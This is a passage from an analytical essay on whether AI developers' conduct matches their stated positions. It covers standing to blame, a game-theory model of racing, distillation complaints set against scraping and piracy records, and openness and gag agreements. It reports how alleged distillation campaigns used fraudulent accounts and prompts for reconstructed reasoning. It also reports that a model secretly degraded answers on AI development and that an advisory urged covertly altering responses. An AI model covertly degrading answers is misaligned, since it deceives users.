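Macalester Bell's main objection to this approach is that hypocrisy is only one of many faults people show when they blame others. Arrogant and petty people blame badly too, but few would say they lose the right to blame. Bell adds that hypocritical blame can still teach its target something. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person need not deny that the rules apply to everyone equally, and that whether blame is useful is a separate question from whether the blamer has a right to it. Their reply reasonably defends the idea of standing, but for policy the usefulness of blame often matters more. A regulator who hears that DeepSeek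 copied a rival's models needs to find out whether it did, regardless of the accuser's standing.

O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, go further and argue that even if hypocrisy is bad, calling it out is worse, because it lets people dismiss a speaker without answering the argument. They cite the campaign to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes at Oxford, where some opponents treated a campaigner's Rhodes scholarship as settling whether the statue should stay. O'Brien and Whelan are right that the scholarship didn't settle the question. But their broader conclusion seems too strong for AI companies if fear of exposure discourages false promises in the way Jeffers and Schaefer describe.

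Proposing a law is also different from blaming someone. A developer that says "we should all have to do this" applies the demand to itself and does not have to accuse anyone. Its lack of standing to blame others therefore weakens its complaints about rivals but has little bearing on the law it proposes.

### Competition as a two-developer game

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a formal version of the train robbery. Suppose two developers must each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a developer values, including profit and safety. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

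| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, the firm gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the firm gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is therefore the firm's best choice whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Exchanging promises would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise. A binding rule would raise each firm's payoff from 1 to 3, so a firm can race and still sincerely lobby for a law against racing.

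Now suppose that the law fines any firm 2 for going fast. Against a careful rival, a firm gets 4 − 2 = 2 for going fast and 3 for being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 − 2 = −1 for going fast and 0 for being careful. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so a firm no longer needs to trust its rival. Any fine above 1 would have this effect if regulators caught every offender. If they caught only half, the average fine would be 1, which would cancel the gain from going fast and leave neither firm with a reason to prefer being careful.

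This is the competition defence, which holds that a developer may break the rule it advocates because following it alone would hurt the developer and would not stop its rivals. Anthropic's revised scaling policy makes a related argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The game supports the defence against a charge of insincerity, because a firm that wants the rule and one that only claims to want it would both go fast, as in the last row of the earlier Bayesian example. But the game does not show that the firm cares about safety, because a company interested only in profit might have the same payoffs if racing were expensive.

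The defence is hard to reconcile with the most serious warnings about AI. A firm that thought its own haste added enough risk of catastrophe to cost it 2 would be careful without any law, since the risk would deter it just as the fine would. A developer that warns of catastrophe and races anyway must therefore think either that its own restraint would barely reduce the danger or that the rewards of racing justify the risk.

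Real developers also compete for years rather than in a single round, so each could offer to be careful for as long as the other was. A firm that broke this arrangement would get 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 less in every later round, because both would then be racing. It would gain nothing overall by breaking the arrangement if it valued each round at least a third as much as the one before. The arrangement depends on each firm seeing what the other does, which is difficult when training happens in private. Still, a developer that cites competition as its defence ought to be able to say what it offered its rivals and how they responded.

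### Where the defence stops

The competition defence covers a developer that will not restrain itself alone but works for a binding rule. The defence fails if the developer obstructs the rule, because a firm with the payoffs in the table would gain if the rule were adopted. A company that lobbies against the rule probably expects to gain more from the race than it admits, perhaps because it is ahead. If it objects only to the drafting, it should be able to describe a version it would support.

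Competition also does not excuse breaking a promise that rivals' actions make no harder to keep. A rival's launch may make a six-month delay ruinous, but it hardly makes it harder for a company to publish test results it already has. Developers sometimes identify such promises themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the same revised policy, Anthropic undertook to keep certain protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do. Given that commitment, it could not fairly use competition as an excuse to remove them.

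A developer that seeks a rule binding only others cannot use the defence either. If the fine of 2 applies only to the rival, the rival does best to be careful and gets 0. The exempt firm goes fast and gets 4, more than the 3 it would get under a rule for everyone. Few bills would exempt a company by name, but a size threshold or an expensive licence that only the leading firms can afford could have much the same effect.

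Critics can also reply that a developer which joined the race helped create the pressure it now cites. A lone developer has no rival to lose customers to, so the payoffs in the table apply only once a second firm has entered. The philosopher G. A. Cohen called this kind of retort "You're involved in it yourself". Todd argues that involvement alone does not remove a person's standing, but can reveal a lack of commitment. In an example Todd borrows from Matt King, Linus is trying to lose weight. Charlie takes him to dinner next to an excellent ice cream shop, then scolds him for eating ice cream. Charlie's choice of restaurant suggests that he never cared much about the diet.

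The conclusions we can draw from a developer's entry into the race likewise depend on why it entered and how it behaved afterwards. A company that pressed for binding rules from the start has a better answer to critics than one that recognised the dangers of racing only after it had taken the lead. Developers can also say that the race would have happened without them, which may be true but is hard to check, and every entrant can say it. Even if the critics are right, they have only weakened the developer's excuse for entering. Both firms in the table would still be better off with the fine, whichever of them started the race.

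## How have developers' demands to protect model outputs fared against their record on training data?

In January 2025 OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had copied its models. By the autumn of 2026 Google and Anthropic had made similar complaints about others, and American officials had backed them. All three companies had trained their models partly on other people's work, often without permission, so critics could easily accuse them of objecting to something they had done themselves.

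### How scraping and distillation work

To scrape the web, a developer runs a program that follows links and saves the text and images it finds. The developer filters the results, removes duplicates and splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then trains a model to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the model slightly after each batch of errors. King, Klyman and colleagues report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers admit they have scraped as much of the English-language web as possible, and that they now buy licences for publishers' proprietary material.

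In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate the rest. In the original technical version, the student also learns from the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with a probability of 0.9 for Canberra and 0.08 for Sydney. Training moves the student's probabilities *q* towards the teacher's probabilities *p* by reducing −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over every possible next token. The student thereby learns that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Madrid. An ordinary customer usually sees only the word Canberra, and so can reduce only −log *q*(Canberra). Customers can recover some of the missing information by having the teacher write out its reasoning or grade the student's answers.

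Distillation is routine. Developers use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built open models at the non-profit institute Ai2, wrote in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026) that most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. His own group drew on a mix of open and closed models. It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. A team might use GPT to label data for a small program that reads PDFs, use that program to produce a large dataset, and then train a new model on it. Lambert asks whether that model is distilled from GPT.

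### The record on consent

Much of what outsiders know about training data comes from lawsuits and journalism, because developers disclose little. Sherman lists allegations that OpenAI scraped *New York Times* articles, used copyrighted books and transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and notes that some of these practices broke other companies' terms of service. In a May 2026 statement, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, Amnesty International argues that scraping personal data without consent is unlawful. It had examined models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, among others, so DeepSeek faces the same criticism as the companies that accuse it.

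American courts have given developers a partial defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. In June 2025, the federal judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

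Other judges reasoned differently that year. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books, but he added that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence of Ross, a start-up that had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed. All three were trial-court decisions, which higher courts can overturn.

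Developers also train on what their customers type. King and colleagues read the privacy policies in force in May 2025 at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not, and four appeared to train on children's chats. A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, so the study is weaker evidence of what each company actually did.

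Lambert writes in Interconnects that the terms for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers to use the models to build competing language models, although the developers have seldom enforced this. A customer therefore may not train a rival model on the answers, even though the developer may train on the customer's questions unless the customer objects.

### The complaints of 2025 and 2026

Little public evidence supported the first complaint. As Sherman recounts, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software query a model. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek declined to comment.

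In February 2026 Google complained that "commercially motivated" actors, whom it did not name, had queried its Gemini model up to 100,000 times to try to clone it, according to Tangermann in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again the same month.

Anthropic made a far more detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and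 mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests.

The prompts fit the methods of distillation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a scoring guide, and provide censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but it did not publish the underlying records. It called for coordinated action by companies and policymakers, and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for controls on chip exports.

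Anthropic accused a fourth company in June. The Standard reports that in a letter to two senators, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was more exchanges than in the three earlier campaigns combined.

An American company, xAI, had meanwhile partly admitted to distilling a rival. During a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk, who owns xAI, whether it had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another. Asked whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly", according to the exchange Lambert quotes.

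### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people responded to Anthropic's February report with jokes. Tangermann quotes one Reddit user who wrote "They robbed the robbers" and another who compared Anthropic to a zoo complaining that someone had stolen the animals it kidnapped from the jungle. Lichtenberg cited Anthropic's settlement with authors and a separate case over scraping Reddit. Sherman had made the same criticism of OpenAI a year earlier, and Tangermann also applied it to Google.

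Some of these critics have an interest in the outcome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which published Sherman's article, campaigns for privacy and would want limits on scraping regardless of what DeepSeek had done. Some media organisations are suing AI developers over training data, so journalists' employers may gain if the public comes to see scraping as theft. Lambert, who makes a different criticism, uses distillation to build models. Software companies that depend on cheap Chinese models would lose money if the government banned those models. These interests are a reason to check the facts, but OpenAI and Anthropic largely accept the central fact about scraping, since they defend their data collection as fair use.

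### Do scraping and distillation differ?

The two practices are alike in some respects and far apart in others.

| | Scraping for training data | The alleged distillation campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Developers seldom asked, and some sites' terms forbade it | Developers had refused it in their terms, and Anthropic did not sell to China |
| Deception | Rarely necessary for public pages | Fake accounts, resellers and disguised traffic |
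| Compensation | Usually none, apart from licences and settlements | Some payment for access, far below the cost of independent development |
| Competition with the source | Indirect for many authors, closer for publishers | Direct, since the new model does the same work |
| Security risk | Mainly to people's privacy | Faster spread of dangerous capabilities, perhaps without safeguards |

The case for treating distillation differently from scraping rests mainly on deception. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone. A company that scrapes a public page copies something its owner has shown to everybody, while one that opens thousands of accounts under false names obtains a service that the seller has specifically refused to sell to it. A distilled model also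 competes with the original for the same customers, which makes it more like Ross's search tool than like Claude, which few people use as a substitute for reading a particular novel. The comparison with Ross is imperfect, because Ross copied text that a publisher owned, and it is doubtful that anyone holds copyright in a model's answers.

The first argument against the distinction is that neither side gave permission. A novelist whose book helped to train Claude never agreed to it, just as Anthropic never agreed to train MiniMax's models. The novelist could hardly have refused in advance, since few people thought of forbidding AI training before chatbots existed. A developer that treats other people's silence as consent but its own terms as binding benefits from having known what to forbid. Distillers have also paid for some of what they took, as federal agencies report that Chinese companies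 bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Most people whose pages went into Claude or GPT received nothing. The defence that scraped material was already public doesn't apply to the books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries.

Anthropic also made a security argument, warning that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons. But much of this danger comes from releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that users could strip the safeguards from one such model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A company that developed the same abilities without distillation and then released the weights would pose much the same risk.

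Distillation mainly makes the risk arrive sooner, and experts disagree about how much sooner. Fedasiuk thinks stopping it would slow Chinese developers but not halt them, because they also do serious research. For instance, DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough came mostly from a change in how it used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Federal agencies, however, call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If the agencies are right, the security case for a rule is much stronger, regardless of how its sponsors got their own data.

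Whether the developers were inconsistent depends on which norm they were publicly defending. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all broken the broad norm against training on other people's work without permission. A narrower norm forbids using a false identity to get what a supplier has refused to sell, and scraping public pages does not break it. Anthropic's pirated books fall between the two, since the pirate libraries had no right to offer them. Anthropic mostly defended the narrower norm, calling distillation legitimate in general and objecting to fraud. OpenAI and Microsoft had complained in 2025 of "unauthorized" access to data, which is closer to the broad norm and left OpenAI more open to the charge of inconsistency.

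### What the government did

Commentators mocked Anthropic's complaint, but Congress took up the issue two months later. On 15 April 2026, Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill against the copying of closed American models by foreign adversaries. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*).

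In a memorandum the next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, promised to work with AI companies against the campaigns and consider sanctions. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to SC Media. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, and Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, to build its Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

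A joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) gave more detail in September. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory made the case less dependent on Anthropic's word, but either its list of the models DeepSeek distilled or the period it gives must be partly wrong. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, after the stated period of late 2024 to mid-2025. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported the same month that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

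In October a Republican and a Democrat proposed another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published a joint report recommending imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

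This official activity was mostly accusations, advice and threats. In June, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the April bill and the administration to sanction the Chinese laboratories, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Advocates also disagreed about whether new law was necessary. Fedasiuk thought the government already had the legal powers it needed, while the Center for Data Innovation argued in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets would probably not be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction.

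### What the ridicule changed

Officials had reasons to act whether or not the developers had behaved well. Pat Harrigan, the Republican sponsor of the October bill, feared that China would stay six to twelve months behind the United States at 5–10% of the cost, then overtake it when American investment faltered. His Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides, wanted the extra time to build safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported both arguments and mentioned the lawsuits over training data. Anyone following the bill could therefore see the objection, but neither sponsor addressed it in his quoted remarks.

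The committee approved the bill unanimously, so the ridicule is unlikely to have reduced its support at that stage. It may have had some effect later, when the bill still had not passed, but most bills in Congress never become law. Nobody has measured how the ridicule affected legislators' trust in Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies may have lost credibility on data ownership but still got help because officials wanted the same outcome for their own reasons.

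The technical objection, that distillation is a normal practice, is reflected more clearly in official statements and proposed legislation. Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" in the same statement that accused Moonshot. The October bill would require the standards agency to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. Amendment text from June, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), describes training that respects a model owner's terms as legitimate research. This distinction cannot be attributed to critics such as Lambert alone, since Anthropic had drawn a similar one in February.

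That amendment would make the owner's terms the test of what is legitimate. The same test would count against any developer that had scraped a website in breach of its terms. But the bill protects only closed, American-owned models, and only from foreign adversaries, so it would give writers no say over training data and would not apply to an American company that distilled another's model. The companies' opponents can fairly object that the rule would bind others but not the companies themselves. However, Congress also had a part in choosing whom to protect, and its members had stated an interest in competition with China.

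Businesses proved harder to persuade than officials. The House Homeland Security Committee, which obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, found that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and competitive. Fedasiuk reports that in July Jensen Huang of Nvidia said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat their American counterparts on price. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models of every kind. The buyers' behaviour suggests that the developers' complaint had little influence on them, but price is enough to explain their choices without any loss of trust in the developers.

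Criticism of its secrecy towards customers led Anthropic to change its conduct within two days. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on how well it would help build advanced language models, saying it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic passed requests that concerned biology or cybersecurity, or that it suspected were distillation, to a weaker model and told the user. But it would make answers about developing advanced language models worse without telling the user.

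Lambert objected the same day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product, and found the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity intellectually consistent. But the hidden limit on AI research seemed to him much more about protecting Anthropic's lead than about safety. He asked why, if safety were the real priority, the company had not made that limit visible too. Lambert said he could no longer trust the model in his own work building models.

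Lambert also found Anthropic's account of distillation not fully believable, because the company had disclosed too little about the facts and about its inability to stop the campaigns. He had little sympathy for Anthropic if the Chinese companies were merely paying for ordinary use in breach of the terms. He suspected that models trained to reason tend to reveal their reasoning, and that suppressing this completely would make them less capable. If he was right, Anthropic would have to weaken its product to protect it, and was asking the government for help instead. Lambert admitted that this explanation was a hypothesis, and he has a professional stake in access to strong models. But his complaint about secrecy did not depend on the hypothesis, because Anthropic itself had announced the hidden limits.

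Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also criticised the policy, calling it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). In a note added to his article, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully address the broken trust.

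Anthropic could reverse this policy alone and at little cost, and the people complaining were its customers. To answer the charge about scraping, it would have to pay many more authors or retrain its models without their work. The reversal did not settle whether developers should secretly weaken a model's answers. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to users they suspected of distillation.

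## How has developers' conduct matched their support for openness?

OpenAI put openness in its name, Meta campaigned for open-source AI, and Elon Musk attacked OpenAI's secrecy before launching his own developer, xAI. All three companies have since kept important parts of their work secret. Whether this makes them inconsistent depends on what they had promised, because people use "openness" for at least four different things:

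- **Published research.** Papers explain how a developer built a model, so that other scientists can check the methods and build on them.
- **Downloadable weights.** Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model, even if nobody outside the company knows how it was made.
- **An open-source licence with data and code.** The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system, but need not release all the data.
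- **Disclosure of risks and practices.** The developer tells outsiders what its safety tests found, where its data came from and what has gone wrong.

A company can become more open in one of these ways and less open in another. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long account of the model's dangers but kept the model's size and training methods secret. The reasons for secrecy also differ. A developer may sensibly withhold a dangerous model's weights because it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, but that does not justify withholding the results of the model's safety tests.

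### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that the organisation would share any patents with the world (quoted in Fortune, 2015). They did not promise to release every model. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote privately to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building advanced AI, and that sharing everything was right in the short term partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed. The emails are good evidence that he had, but they also show that the founders had not told the public they expected to become less open.

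OpenAI then revised its position openly and gave its reasons. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while looking for evidence of misuse, and released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence.

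OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for sharing less about GPT-4. Sutskever told a reporter that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past (Vincent, 2023, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). This was unusually frank, and by Jordan and colleagues' account it should have damaged trust in OpenAI less than pretending that safety was the only reason. In 2024, OpenAI removed the mention of safety from its official mission statement (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

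OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with downloadable weights and a permissive licence, but without the training data. To check the risk, its researchers trained the larger model to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Seven months earlier, just after DeepSeek's release, Altman had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Critics had been saying so for years, so the timing suggests that a competitor's success did more than their criticism to change OpenAI's policy.

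Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its founding commitments. His first complaint objected to the secrecy around GPT-4, but the case that reached trial mainly concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission by becoming a commercial company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm since at least 2017 and had registered a company to serve as one, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported.

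### Meta

Meta made the fullest public case for open AI. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He added that releasing models would not undercut Meta's business, because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta's decision to release them is therefore only weak evidence that its executives believed the arguments about safety.

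Llama 3.1, the model Zuckerberg was promoting, was not open source by the usual definition. Its licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it banned certain uses. The Open Source Initiative objected that open-source licences may not discriminate between users or restrict what they do. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI existed and that older definitions did not fit such complex systems. The point about complexity is reasonable, since a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. But it doesn't answer the objection to the 700-million limit, which would break the usual definition for any software.

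Until Llama 3.1, Meta's licence forbade using a Llama model's answers to improve other language models. So Meta was calling its models open while restricting distillation in much the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta has since become less open. It published a detailed research paper on Llama 3 but none when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights and said it hoped to open later versions.

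Effron and colleagues showed that observers tend to find it more hypocritical to advocate openness and later retreat from it than to do the reverse. Meta has a partial defence, because Zuckerberg said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop releasing models if it came to think this irresponsible. The defence would be stronger if Meta had named an ability in Muse Spark that made its weights too dangerous to release. Without that, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta withheld the weights for safety or commercial reasons.

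Meta's arguments for openness had some influence while it still acted on them. In 2024 it told California legislators that a proposed safety bill, SB 1047, would discourage companies from releasing open models. The governor vetoed the bill, but he gave other reasons. That July the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, after hearing from many companies and researchers, advised against restricting open weights for now. It wrote about models with "widely available" weights, so it could accept the case for downloadable weights without deciding whether Llama was open source, as Meta claimed.

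### xAI

Musk complained in February 2023 that OpenAI, which he had named and helped to fund as an open-source non-profit, had become a closed company seeking maximum profit. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he favoured a weaker norm for himself, under which models would be open-sourced after a delay of perhaps six months.

In March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, xAI released the weights of Grok-1 under a standard open-source licence, without the training data. This was more than OpenAI had done for any language model since GPT-2. But Grok-1 was well behind the leading models, so xAI gave up little by releasing it. xAI did not release the weights of its next major model, Grok 2.5, until August 2025, about a year after the Grok 2 series first appeared and a month after the launch of Grok 4. The new licence forbade people to use the model to train other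 models. Musk gave a product reason for the delay rather than a safety one, saying that xAI would open each version once its successor was mature.

Musk was late by his own six-month standard, and keeping xAI's best models closed was inconsistent with the standard he applied to OpenAI. He could reply that xAI had never been a charity and had not raised donations by promising openness. That distinction is fair for a court deciding whether OpenAI misused charitable assets, but it is less persuasive to the public because Musk had criticised closed models as well as broken promises. xAI's closed models gave his opponents an obvious retort, but the jury decided the case on its timing, so the retort had no visible effect on the result.

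### Open-washing and the transparency index

Researchers call it "open-washing" when a company describes a product as open to improve its reputation but withholds what openness requires. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined more than 45 AI systems that generate text or images. They judged each as open, partly open or closed on 14 features, including its training data, code, documentation and licence. Developers released little beyond the weights for many systems advertised as open source, and were especially secretive about data. Small organisations with far less money often disclosed more than Meta, so cost alone does not explain the secrecy.

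Developers have a legal reason to call their models open source. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that companies might release just enough to qualify. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines under which a licence does not count as open source if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. On this point the Commission adopted the same definition as Meta's critics rather than Meta's own, though the critics may not have influenced its decision.

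The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more broadly. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they built their models, how the models worked and how people used them. The best scores ranged from 47 to 54 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

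| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

Meta had the highest score in 2023, but by 2025 it was below the average and below OpenAI, whose scored model was not available for download. The researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies between editions, so part of each fall may come from stricter questions, and comparisons within a single year are more reliable. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which shows that a company can meet nearly all the indicators and still sell models. Stanford HAI reported that xAI shared no information about the data behind Grok 3, the model's risks or what it did to reduce them. xAI's score does not cover any disclosures about later models.

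Companies that released weights scored above the average as a group, mainly because of IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also released weights but scored below the average. Releasing weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will explain its risks and practices.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* concluded that disclosure depends mostly on each company's priorities and little on industry-wide incentives. It also found that the four companies that sold mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may demand this information before they buy. If so, a poor record on openness could lose a developer some of these customers even if the public never hears of it, though the index did not measure sales.

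### Agreements that silenced former employees

Employees often learn about a risk before anyone else, so outsiders also depend on what staff are allowed to say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They could not mention that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much made his warnings much harder to dismiss as a career move.

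Altman apologised within a day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. The signatures made his explanation harder to believe, though they do not prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and would let them keep their shares.

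Anthropic had used such clauses too. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that some severance agreements had barred former staff from criticising the company, and that some had been unclear about whether people could disclose that restriction. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Nobody showed that Anthropic had threatened to take back earned shares, and it drew much less criticism.

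These agreements affected policy more clearly than any dispute over weights did. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks and an end to agreements that forbid criticism. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned Altman about the agreements that August and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids large developers to prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. Legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers, but the agreements gave campaigners a documented example that OpenAI had already conceded was wrong.

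### The redacted evidence on Anthropic

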